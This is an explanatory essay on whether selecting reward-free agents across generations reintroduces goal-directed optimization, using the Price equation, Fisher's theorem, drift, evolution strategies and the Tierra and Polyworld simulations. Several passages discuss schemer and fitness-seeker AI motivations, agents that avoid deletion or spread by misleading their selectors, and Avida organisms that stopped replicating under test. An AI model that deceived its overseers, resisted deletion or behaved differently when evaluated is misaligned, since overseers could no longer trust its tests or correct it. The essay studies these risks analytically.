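# Does Selecting Agents Across Generations Bring Back Goal-Directed Optimization?

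## What it means to select agents that receive no reward

Selection across generations changes a population of artificial agents without teaching any individual agent. Some agents leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their parents, so the make-up of the population shifts. Biologists have studied this process since Darwin, and people began trying to reproduce it in computers around the time the first computers were built. It matters for AI safety because differences in how agents survive and multiply may bring back some goal-directed optimization, even when a designer gives the agents no reward to pursue.

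A simulation could run ten thousand creatures that move around a grid of squares, each controlled by a small neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs an action. The numbers inside each network, its weights, differ slightly from creature to creature. They stay the same from a creature's birth to its death, so no creature ever learns anything. Every action uses energy, and the simulator deletes any creature that runs out. A creature that gathers a surplus can use it to produce a child, whose network is a copy of the parent's with a little random noise added to every weight. No creature receives a score for how well it is doing.

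Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, built a world of this kind. Their creatures also need water, and a building material for their offspring, and they die of old age if nothing else gets them first. The networks have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory from one step to the next. The usual mathematical model of several agents in one environment includes a reward function, which assigns each agent a number at each step. Bejjani and colleagues delete that function and add another, which records who is alive and who their parents were. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the study: "the only way an agent changes is through mutation". (Strictly speaking, not even mutation changes an agent. It makes a child that differs from its parent.)

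A reward signal is a number that an agent receives during its life and that changes its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, a learning rule uses that number to adjust the agent so that it collects more reward. The creatures on the grid have no reward signal, but they do have an agent design, which is whatever passes from one agent to the next. Their design consists of weights, but elsewhere it could be a program's code or the system prompt that tells a language model how to behave. A generation is one round in which some designs disappear and others multiply, usually with changes, though on the grid the rounds overlap because births and deaths happen all the time. A design together with its ancestors and descendants forms a lineage. Learning within one agent's life is called the inner loop. Selection among agents across lives is called the outer loop, and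 it is the only loop the grid has.

An exploit is a way of surviving or scoring well that the designer did not intend. Suppose a bug let creatures rest in corners without using energy. Creatures whose weights happened to send them into corners would starve less often, and their descendants would soon crowd the corners, even if no creature ever noticed the bug.

Fitness is the number of copies a design leaves in a given time, whether or not anyone counts them. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes two types of organism that both split into two, so every individual has the same number of offspring, but one type splits sooner. If type A takes one day and type B takes two, A doubles ten times in ten days and B doubles five times, so from equal starts A outnumbers B by 32 to 1. A program that copies itself can likewise have an advantage over others solely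 because it copies faster.

### Three conditions, none of them about reward

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

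A population will evolve as long as Lewontin's three principles hold. The creatures on the grid easily meet them because their weights differ, some starve sooner than others, and children inherit their parents' weights plus noise. Evolution here does not require reward or anyone's intention. Lewontin stresses how little the principles specify. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, and rates of survival and reproduction can differ for any reason. Resources need not even be scarce, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same logic, selection can occur whether a simulator copies a file of weights or an engineer copies the system prompt that drew the fewest complaints.

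Later authors have loosened the third principle. Godfrey-Smith points out that fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more children in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children individuals have. Lewontin's own later wording, reproduced in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires only that the variation be partly heritable. On Godfrey-Smith's account, the variation need not be random either, so a population of designs that an engineer edits on purpose can still evolve by selection. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology. This settles a point of definition, but whether a human chooser changes what the survivors are like is a separate dispute.

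Heredity is the condition people forget most easily. If creatures on the grid died but none were born, the worst foragers would die first and the average creature would get better, but the population could never contain a design that was not there on the first day. Godfrey-Smith calls this case culling, and on balance he does not count it as evolution by natural selection. Copying with changes gives the process most of its power, because it lets each round start from where the last one ended.

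### Explicit and implicit fitness

In many engineering uses of evolution, someone writes down a score. An experimenter might run each design for a minute, measure how far its robot walked, and copy the best tenth. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes this kind of fitness function as an explicit rule that determines which individuals may reproduce. The grid has no such rule, so fitness there is implicit and results only from who survives and reproduces. Taylor's earlier essay *Creativity in Evolution* traces this kind of selection to competition for limited resources such as computer memory or processor time, and notes that an individual's fitness changes whenever others are born or die. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that no one has defined a fitness function in nature either.

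Neither kind of fitness is a reward signal. The walking robot doesn't learn from the experimenter's measurement of its distance, and its weights stay fixed throughout its one-minute trial. So agents that receive no reward may still be scored by someone in the outer loop. Selection in the outer loop is also less precise than learning. A learning rule can credit a particular action at a particular moment, whereas a surviving design passes on all its habits, including those that didn't help it survive.

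Many systems combine selection by a score with selection by the surroundings. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews experiments in which robots pass their control programs to other robots they meet. The experimenter may score the robots on a task, but a program that steers its robot towards other robots gets more chances to spread, whatever its score. The two kinds of selection can even conflict, for instance when the task is risky. An observer therefore can't learn everything the system selects for from the score alone.

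Implicit fitness is not free of design either. Someone chose what an action costs on the grid and how much a creature must save before it can have a child. What the designer gives up is knowing in advance which behaviour those prices will favour. Thomas Ray, who built an early world of self-copying programs, counted this as an advantage. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Ray looked forward to "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". A reader who worries about control may take that sentence differently. (The terms have a second use: Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* calls a written fitness function more explicit the more components it has, which is another matter.)

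### Why leaving out the reward looked safer

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) remarks that a biologist would find no rewards in the environment, although reinforcement learning assumes that the environment provides them. The absence of reward is appealing for AI safety. Some researchers predict that powerful AI systems will come to pursue reward for its own sake, one of several predictions that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares. Such a system might use any means to get reward, including means its developers would hate. An agent with no reward signal has no reward to pursue. If it also learns nothing during its life, it cannot learn new behaviors between testing and use. And where fitness is implicit, nobody has written an objective that could turn out to be wrong.

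All of this holds for the single agent, but the agents' behaviour does change the population. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that we should expect AI systems to contain whatever patterns of computation lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns selected. Reward is one way this can happen, but survival and copying can still select patterns when there is no reward.

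### Selection and control

Saying that such a population is "optimizing" something is ambiguous, because people use the word for two different activities, which Abram Demski distinguishes in *Selection vs Control*. In selection, a process makes many candidates, gets feedback on each, and keeps some. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that tries one candidate solution after another and outputs one. In control, a system steers a single trajectory and can't go back to try another. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and corrects its course as it flies.

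Simulated annealing and the missile are both called optimization because each hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. Demski starts from a measure of how small the target is, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. But the two spaces differ in kind. Simulated annealing can make and test its candidates, so anyone can compare its output with a random pick. The missile's alternatives are flights that never took place, so an observer has to decide which imaginary flights to count. The observer may also have to guess the target, since a controller need not contain any statement of its aim.

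On the grid, the outer loop is selection, and whatever a creature does between birth and death is control, good or bad. One process can contain the other. Natural selection produces controllers. A chess program is a controller because it plays one game at a time and every move counts, yet it chooses each move by running a selection process internally.

Natural selection is a less clear case of selection than simulated annealing. One commenter on Demski's essay objected that it can only modify existing designs, that a design's worth depends on what came before it, and that there is no final output. Demski still classifies it as selection, but admits that it looks like a process in which every step counts as it happens. The objection is strongest where fitness is implicit. Creatures that strip a valley of food change what a good design for that valley would be, so no fixed score ranks generation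 1,000 above generation 10. Even so, many variants ran and only some left copies, so the population has gone through selection, whether or not it has been moving towards anything.

### Four questions inside one

Does selection across generations bring back goal-directed optimization? Two people can agree on every fact about the grid and answer differently, because the question has at least four readings:

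1. Is the population under optimization pressure?
2. Does behaviour become adapted, as if it had a purpose?
3. Do the agents come to contain an internal goal?
4. Is that goal survival or copying?

An internal goal is an agent's internal representation of an outcome, which it uses to choose its actions. A thermostat that stores a target temperature has a very simple one. Having an internal goal requires less than being an inner optimizer, a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective of its own.

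Selection pressure exists whenever a heritable trait is correlated with leaving more copies, a relation that the Price equation makes exact. This pressure can exist without producing purposeful behaviour. If the creatures differed only in how much energy they burn at rest, those that burn less would spread, and all of them would keep wandering as aimlessly as before. Selection can spread a useful behaviour only after mutation has produced it, and while the behaviour is still rare, drift (plain chance in who leaves copies) can eliminate it. Taylor, reviewing decades of virtual worlds, concluded that self-reproduction, heritable mutation and selection are not enough by themselves to explain an open-ended growth of complexity.

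Adapted behaviour need not come from a goal. Demski quotes the example of a bottle cap from earlier writing on inner optimizers. The cap keeps water in the bottle because people have optimized it for that job, but it optimizes nothing itself. Plants are a harder case, because they do complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target. A creature on the grid that walks to the shore whenever it runs dry looks as if it wants to drink, but its network may only link one pattern of sensor readings to the action "move forward".

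Behaviour is a weaker guide to goals in more capable agents. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of AI system that selection on behaviour could favour equally. A fitness-seeker pursues its own selection, or something that closely causes it. A schemer wants something else, such as a great many paperclips in the distant future, and works to get selected because that helps. A kludge is a patchwork of narrow drives and rote habits that happen to produce behaviour that gets selected. The essay uses "motivation" to predict what a system will do and makes no claim about its machinery, so a kludge in this sense may have no internal goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the difference matters because systems that behave almost identically in training can do radically different things afterwards. Even if someone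 does find an internal goal, it need not come from selection among copies, since a language model may have picked it up from human text before anyone copied or deleted any variants.

If a creature does have a goal, the obvious candidate on the grid is food. A creature that represents food and heads for it will leave copies without representing copies or its own survival. To have survival as a goal, an agent must represent its own continuation, which is much harder for a small network with no memory than for a language model that knows how its developers choose between versions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that, for such models, the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible. Ruling out a survival goal is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent with a different goal can still have good reason to avoid deletion,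 as the schemer does when its goal is paperclips.

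## How differences in survival become optimization pressure

An observer can calculate the selection pressure on a trait even if no one scores the agents. Using an equation that George Price published in 1970, the observer needs to know only how many copies each agent left and the trait's values in the parents and their offspring.

### The Price equation

The trait can be anything expressed as a number, such as the energy a creature burns at rest. Each parent belongs to one type. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has fitness wᵢ (copies per member) and trait value zᵢ. The population's mean fitness is W, and its mean trait value is Z. Frank (2012) derives the equation from these definitions in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

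Primes mark the next generation, with a slightly odd meaning. The share qᵢ′ counts everyone who descends from type i, whether or not they still look like type i, and zᵢ′ is the average trait value among those descendants. By the definition of fitness, qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/W. The change in the trait mean is

ΔZ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ splits the change into two sums:

ΔZ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

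Now put qᵢwᵢ/W in place of qᵢ′. The left-hand sum becomes Σqᵢ(wᵢ/W − 1)zᵢ, which is the covariance of fitness and trait, divided by W. The right-hand sum becomes the average of wᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ), also divided by W. Multiplying through by W gives the Price equation:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance term is the selection pressure. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait is unrelated to copying or all the agents are alike. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), is the average difference in the trait between children and their parents, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves. On the grid, this difference comes from mutation. If an engineer rewrote the surviving system prompts before copying them, those changes would also count toward this term. Frank stresses that it covers every influence the covariance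 leaves out, including lightning strikes and new food sources.

Some critics think the equation is empty. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you must always score one goal more than your opponent. Frank replies that he had called it a mathematical tautology himself, and that much useful mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a different way. The critics are right that the equation predicts very little by itself, since it covers a single step and needs new fitnesses for the next. But because it holds for every system of copying, it also applies to agents that receive no reward.

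Two cautions apply to reading the covariance as a cause. If w is the number of copies agents actually left, the covariance includes luck, so measuring selection pressure requires expected copies or an average over many runs. The covariance can also be positive for a trait that does nothing, because the trait comes along with another that helps. (A version of the equation for several traits handles that case, and another version splits selection between groups from selection within them.)

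### A trait that leaves a fifth more copies

Suppose 10% of agents carry some trait, and carriers leave an average of 1.2 copies each while the others leave 1.0. If the trait is scored as 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, as in *The Price equation program* (2018), its mean is the carriers' share. Mean fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02. The covariance between fitness and the trait is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.10 = 0.018. If children always match their parents, the Price equation's transmission term is zero, and the carriers' share rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%.

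Later generations are easier to follow using odds. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 after about 12 generations and 99 to 1 after about 37.

If the trait starts in one agent in a million, it needs about 76 generations to reach half. After 37 generations, when the trait that started at 10% has spread to nearly every agent, the rare one is still in fewer than one agent in a thousand. The advantage is the same in both cases, but the covariance is tiny while nearly all agents are alike. Selection is therefore slow to spread rare good variants, and anyone watching only the averages would see almost no change for dozens of generations and then a fairly sudden one.

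Imperfect copying can stop a favored trait from spreading. If 15% of carriers' children lack the trait, the transmission term at a 10% share is 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.15) = −0.018, which cancels the covariance. The trait then stays at 10% indefinitely, even though carriers leave 20% more children than non-carriers.

### Selection as updating on evidence

The rule that moved the share from 10% to 11.8% is the discrete replicator equation: a type's new share equals its old share times its fitness, divided by mean fitness. Bayes' rule for revising beliefs has the same form. Iacovacci (2026) compares the two in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, where a hypothesis's prior probability corresponds to a type's old share, its likelihood (how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true) to fitness, and the overall probability of the evidence to mean fitness. Someone who gives a hypothesis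 a 10% chance, then sees evidence 1.2 times as likely if it is true as if it is false, should move to 11.8%.

On this picture, a population stores evidence about which designs get copied. Some biologists go further and say that the population is learning about its world. Iacovacci is unconvinced and traces the observation to Harper and Shalizi, who made it independently in 2009. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) treats Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of replicator dynamics, rather than the reverse, because the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe it. The fitness of a design, by contrast, often depends on how many agents share it. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) also treats replicator dynamics as the more general of the two.

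Mutation is another difference between evolution and Bayesian updating. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) treats selection alone as Bayesian updating, but Iacovacci cites its further result that no Bayesian update reproduces selection and mutation together. Mutation corresponds instead to a forecasting step, in which hypotheses turn into one another before any new evidence arrives. Without mutation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero however fit it would be, just as no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero. Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a long series of experiments in which each mutant child is the treated subject and its parent is the control.

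Even where the analogy is exact, the "evidence" is only about how often agents are copied. If agents multiply by misleading the people who choose among them, the population shifts towards agents that mislead.

### How much one generation can teach

By analogy with evidence, we can measure selection in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a designer keeps the top fraction q of candidates, each choice of a survivor supplies at most log₂(1/q) bits. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive. That is one child in eight, or 3 bits. An engineer who keeps one prompt out of eight in each of ten rounds has applied at most 30 bits of selection, about as much as picking the best of a billion prompts in a single round.

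The spread of the trait that began in one agent in a million can also be measured in bits. Taking it to the whole population means singling out one possibility in a million, which is about 20 bits. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1.2, or about 0.26 bits, so the spread again takes 76 generations. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes an older version of this calculation, crediting Haldane with showing that the number of deaths needed to establish a variant doesn't depend on how strong selection is, and Kimura with recognising that number as the information gained.

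People have argued for decades about whether a whole population faces the same ceiling as a single choice. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a 1995 result that a species whose couples have N offspring each can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. In David MacKay's 1999 model, sexual recombination allowed gains of the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a human-sized genome, that is thousands of times faster. Worden objects that MacKay let every gene contribute separately to fitness, whereas the parts of an eye or an enzyme pathway have to work together. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* brought the speed limit into writing about AI, and it now carries corrections. One of them reports a simulation in which the genetic information a species could support scaled with the inverse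 square of the mutation rate.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general bound that explains part of the disagreement. They measure selection by how unequal the agents' chances of reproducing are. Keeping only the top fraction q amounts to log₂(1/q) bits of selection. A population of N asexual agents can gain at most N times that amount, because each of the N places in the next generation involves a separate draw of a parent. With 1,000 agents and one in eight kept, the limit is 3,000 bits a generation. Populations only get near this limit when selection is weak. If selection is so harsh that one variant takes over in a single generation, the population gains only one bit per bit of selection, which earlier analyses that ignored chance had taken for the general case. So log₂(1/q) is a safe limit when one survivor founds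 each new round, but it is too strict for a large population in which many small differences spread at once.

### When selection follows a gradient

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Gradient ascent on fitness would use the same procedure to increase the number of copies made of a design. Selection doesn't compute a gradient, but under some conditions it moves a design in nearly the same direction as gradient ascent would.

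*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows where the gradient comes from. If we fit a straight line to fitness as a function of a trait, the covariance in the Price equation equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait. With many traits, the covariance becomes the matrix of their variances and covariances times a list of slopes. As the population concentrates around its mean, the slopes approach the gradient of fitness at that point. Because the matrix multiplies the slopes, selection moves the population quickly along directions in which agents vary a lot and not at all along directions in which they don't vary.

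*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter result for a single network with no population. The researchers repeatedly mutate the network by adding a small random number to every weight. They always keep a mutant whose error is no higher, and they keep one whose error is higher by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes them reject worse mutants more often. For very small mutations, the network follows gradient descent plus random noise, with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise. If they never accept a worse mutant, the network still moves along the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness of the slope.

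Put in terms of fitness, the correspondence needs four things:

1. Mutations are small compared with the distance over which the slope of fitness changes.
2. They are random and equally likely in every direction.
3. The chance of keeping a mutant depends on its fitness relative to its parent's, in a way that favours improvements.
4. Fitness is a fixed function of the design while all this goes on.

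The match is exact only in the limit of vanishing mutations, though Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with mutations of finite size. They exclude schemes that change the network's wiring or let members of a population exchange information. The grid fails the fourth condition because a creature's prospects depend on what the other creatures are doing. A breeding programme that runs small variants of one network through the same test every time comes much closer to meeting the conditions. In such a programme, if gradient descent would move the network towards an exploit, selection would move its lineage towards it too, even if the agent never receives a reward signal.

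Evolution strategies, a family of methods now used on language models, rely on this correspondence so heavily that "selection" is barely the right word for them. A program makes randomly altered copies of a parent model, scores each one, and moves the parent towards the alterations that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to adjust all the weights of models with billions of parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that a population of 30 was enough, when people had assumed that thousands were necessary. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that for nearly all of training, the altered copies did worse than their parent, yet the parent kept getting better. Keeping the best child and discarding the parent would often have made things worse. The parent improves because the scores of many bad copies, taken together,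 still show which direction of change is an improvement. A creature on the grid doesn't benefit in this way, because nothing averages the results of its failed siblings.

### Does selection maximize anything?

To ask whether selection maximizes fitness, let the trait in the Price equation be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the equation becomes

ΔW = Var(w)/W + E(w × Δw)/W

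If every child has exactly its parent's fitness, the transmission term is zero. Because a variance is never negative, mean fitness then rises until all the agents are equally fit. In the earlier example the variance is 0.0036, and mean fitness goes from 1.02 to about 1.0235. This is a simple form of what the geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Many biologists took the theorem to mean that populations always become better adapted.

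Differences in survival do not become optimization pressure. Suppose agents share a limited resource, and some grab more than their share. When a fraction g of the population are grabbers, each frugal agent leaves 1.2 − 0.4g copies and each grabber leaves 0.1 more. Grabbers do better at every value of g, so they spread until they are the whole population. As they spread, selection alone lowers mean fitness from 1.2, when everyone is frugal, to 0.9, when everyone grabs. At 0.9 copies per agent, the population shrinks towards extinction.

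The equation still balances. At the halfway point, grabbers leave 1.1 copies and frugal agents 1.0, and the variance term adds about 0.0024 to mean fitness. But all offspring grow up among more grabbers than their parents did, which subtracts about 0.0095. On the reading most specialists now accept, Fisher's theorem concerns only the 0.0024 gain. According to *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) still reads the theorem as a claim about mean fitness, and treats it as an unproved postulate. It finds that, in the systems it studies, the postulate holds only if the table of interactions is symmetric, meaning that any two types affect each other's fitness equally, which grabbers and frugal agents do not.

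Changes in the surroundings can have the same effect without any grabbers. Fisher included a term for the deterioration of the environment, and Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, adds others, including one for new variation from mutation. A population can improve by Fisher's measure in every generation and still do worse overall because its food is running out or its rivals are improving too.

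Alan Grafen has made the most sustained case that selection nevertheless resembles maximization. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) argues that mean fitness is the wrong quantity to consider, because the maximization is over an individual's options. A biologist explaining the shape of an eye, for example, asks which of the shapes an animal could have would give it the most descendants. Grafen therefore defines an optimization problem, which is to find the feasible phenotype (body or behaviour) with the highest fitness, and links it to the Price equation. If everyone in the population has equal fitness, and no feasible alternative would spread if one individual adopted it, then every individual's phenotype already solves the problem.

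Grafen admits that his simplest links are very obvious, and says he spells them out to see what has to change in harder cases. *The purpose of adaptation* draws a bolder conclusion from Fisher and Price, that natural selection makes organisms appear to have the purpose of maximizing fitness, even if they don't fully succeed.

The grabbers show what is attractive about the individual view. In a population made up entirely of grabbers, an agent that turned frugal would leave 0.8 copies instead of 0.9. Every agent is therefore doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, even as the population dies out. (Grafen's 2008 model leaves out social interaction, so it doesn't prove anything about this case.)

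In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch sorts claims that natural selection maximizes fitness by whether they concern the population's mean fitness or each individual's own, and by whether they describe where evolution stops or which way it moves. Claims about mean fitness fail badly. In 1964 Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which mean fitness falls over time, and when fitness depends on how common each type is (frequency dependence), a population can even settle at a fitness minimum. Claims about individuals do better but still have counterexamples. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause disease, so a stable human population keeps producing people who lack the best combination. Birch concludes that Fisher's theorem and Grafen's links do not establish a general law of maximization, and suggests looking for principles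 that hold under stated conditions.

That advice suits artificial agents well, because their conditions are often known. Some of the biologists' problems disappear when a program copies each design whole, because good combinations aren't broken up by mixing two parents' genes. Frequency dependence remains wherever agents compete or cooperate. If each robot walks alone across the same floor and the longest distance wins, a design's score doesn't depend on the others, and "optimizing for distance" fairly describes what the outer loop does. Such a description fits the grid much less well, because the grid has no fixed score.

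Selection may not find the best design even when the score is fixed. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a standard model of a genome with five million sites. If each site contributes separately to fitness, evolution always reaches the best genome, after changing about three quarters of a random starting sequence. If every site affects every other, evolution gets stuck after about 17 improvements because any single change would then lower fitness. The rest of the genome is still random, but anyone testing small changes to it would conclude that selection had tuned every site.

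### Drift

The estimate that the one-in-a-million trait needs 76 generations leaves out chance. In a population of a million, only one agent has the trait at first. If the number of copies that agent leaves varies randomly around an average of 1.2, following a Poisson distribution, it has a 30% chance of leaving none, and its lineage eventually dies out about 69% of the time. Most traits with this advantage therefore have to arise more than once before they spread.

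The usual rule of thumb is to multiply a variant's advantage, s, by the population size, N. Selection outweighs drift when the result is well above 1, and drift dominates when it is well below 1. Hledík and colleagues found this transition in their simulations, where the information that selection maintained at a single gene rose most steeply around N × s = 1. In a population of 10,000, selection barely affects variants with an advantage of less than about 0.01%. An engineer breeding 20 system prompts can't rely on selection to favour anything worth less than about 5%.

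The rule applies to each heritable difference separately, and a trait that depends on many of them can respond strongly even if drift dominates every one. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each giving an advantage of 1%. N × s was only 0.4, and the distribution of variants at any one gene looked much as it would without selection. But the shift in the trait, summed over all the genes, came to 88 bits. Their simulation shuffled genes freely between parents, and without that shuffling a population maintains less information under the same amount of selection. A neural network also spreads its behaviour over many weights, so finding no trace of selection on any single weight wouldn't show that selection hadn't affected the behaviour.

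Stronger selection does not always favor better individuals. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models individuals that inherit a true quality but are selected on noisy performance. Moderate selection reliably preserves the best genotypes, while very strong selection can favor the luckiest performers instead. Similarly, if an engineer tries a thousand similar prompts on ten tasks each and keeps only the top scorer, that prompt's lead is probably due to luck.

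### Too much mutation

Selection needs mutation to supply new designs, but mutation also damages the designs selection has already found. While the trait with a 20% advantage is rare, each carrier leaves an average of 1.2 copies, and the trait persists only if at least one of them, on average, still has it. If mutation removes the trait from more than one in six copies, the trait disappears, even though nothing in the population is better. The chemist Manfred Eigen described the same limit for whole genomes, and biologists know it as the error catastrophe.

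Longer designs run into this limit sooner because they have more places for errors to occur. Hledík and colleagues cite a result by Watkins that organisms without recombination can maintain no more than roughly ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate per site. With 10,000 agents and one error per thousand sites, that is about 9,000 bits. A hundred times as many agents would raise the limit only by half, while halving the error rate would double it.

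High mutation also favors designs whose slightly damaged copies still work over better but more fragile ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows this with a model in which fitness forms a smooth peak. If mutations are large compared with the width of the peak, most children of the best design are less fit than their parent, and the lineage grows much more slowly than its best member could. For designs with two adjustable numbers, Harris's formula implies that a peak of height 2.0 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports long-run growth of about 0.76 per generation. A peak half as high and ten times as wide supports about 0.90, so its descendants take over. Biologists call this effect survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

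Harris mainly studies nonrandom mutation, in which AI systems write their own successors. A child may then have very little in common with its parent, and there is no reason to expect the small, unbiased changes that the gradient result depends on. Mean fitness could fall in every generation, as it would if each system had only one possible successor and that successor was always less fit. A system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants design their own successors. Harris makes two further assumptions to get a maximizing result. If fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose line goes on reproducing the same design, then fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable design attains.

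## What evolves in simulated worlds with no fitness function

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built simulated worlds in which nobody scores the inhabitants, which may be programs, animals or robots. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, likens evolution that uses a written score to horse breeding, because the selection reflects a human goal. Researchers typically use worlds without a score to study evolution rather than to solve engineering problems. These worlds are also a fairly direct test of whether optimization returns once a designer has removed both the reward signal and the score.

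### Tierra and its parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program he had written by hand. The program found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same length, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and started again. Every copy had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns. Once the memory was about 80% full, the operating system began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner. The operating system also occasionally flipped a bit at random, so some copies differed from their parents.

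Programs in Tierra find places in the code by searching for short patterns of filler instructions, which work as labels. In the original program, the label on the copying routine differed by one bit from the label on the program's end. If a mutation flipped that bit, the program calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only the first 45 into its child. The child had no copying routine, so it could not reproduce alone.

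But Tierra protected each program's memory only against writing, so any program could read and run its neighbours' code. When the short program called for a copying routine, the system searched the nearby memory, found the routine inside an 80-instruction neighbour, and ran it there. Ray called the short programs parasites. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed better for space because they had little more than half as much code to copy.

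Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and the other programs then evolved in response. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, its descendants soon died out, whereas parasites and the original program could coexist indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites' reliance on other programs' code. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control, so the parasite's processor kept copying the hyper-parasite.

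Ray had designed the ancestor to do nothing except copy itself. The University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, quotes Ray as saying, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". It also reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Ray had at least foreseen one danger. Tierra ran on a simulated computer partly because programs evolving in a real computer's machine code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate. (In Avida, a later world of the same kind, organisms evolved that stopped replicating when the experimenter tested them.)

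### Polyworld and its cannibals

Polyworld (1994) simulates animals instead of programs. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes populations of over 300 on a flat plain, each animal with a neural network of up to about 200 neurons. An animal sees a strip of coloured pixels, and its network controls how much it eats, mates, fights, moves and turns. Everything it does uses energy, including thinking. Dead animals become food. When two animals overlap and both try to mate, they have a child with a mix of their genes. The connections in each network change during life according to which neurons are active together, so the animals learn without a reward signal.

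Some Polyworld runs begin by scoring animals for eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy to spare, and just moving. If too few animals are having children, the program adds more, sometimes by breeding the highest scorers so far. Once the animals have enough children to sustain the population, the program stops adding more and selection depends only on survival. Some populations never needed these additions. Yaeger counted those that always needed them as failures.

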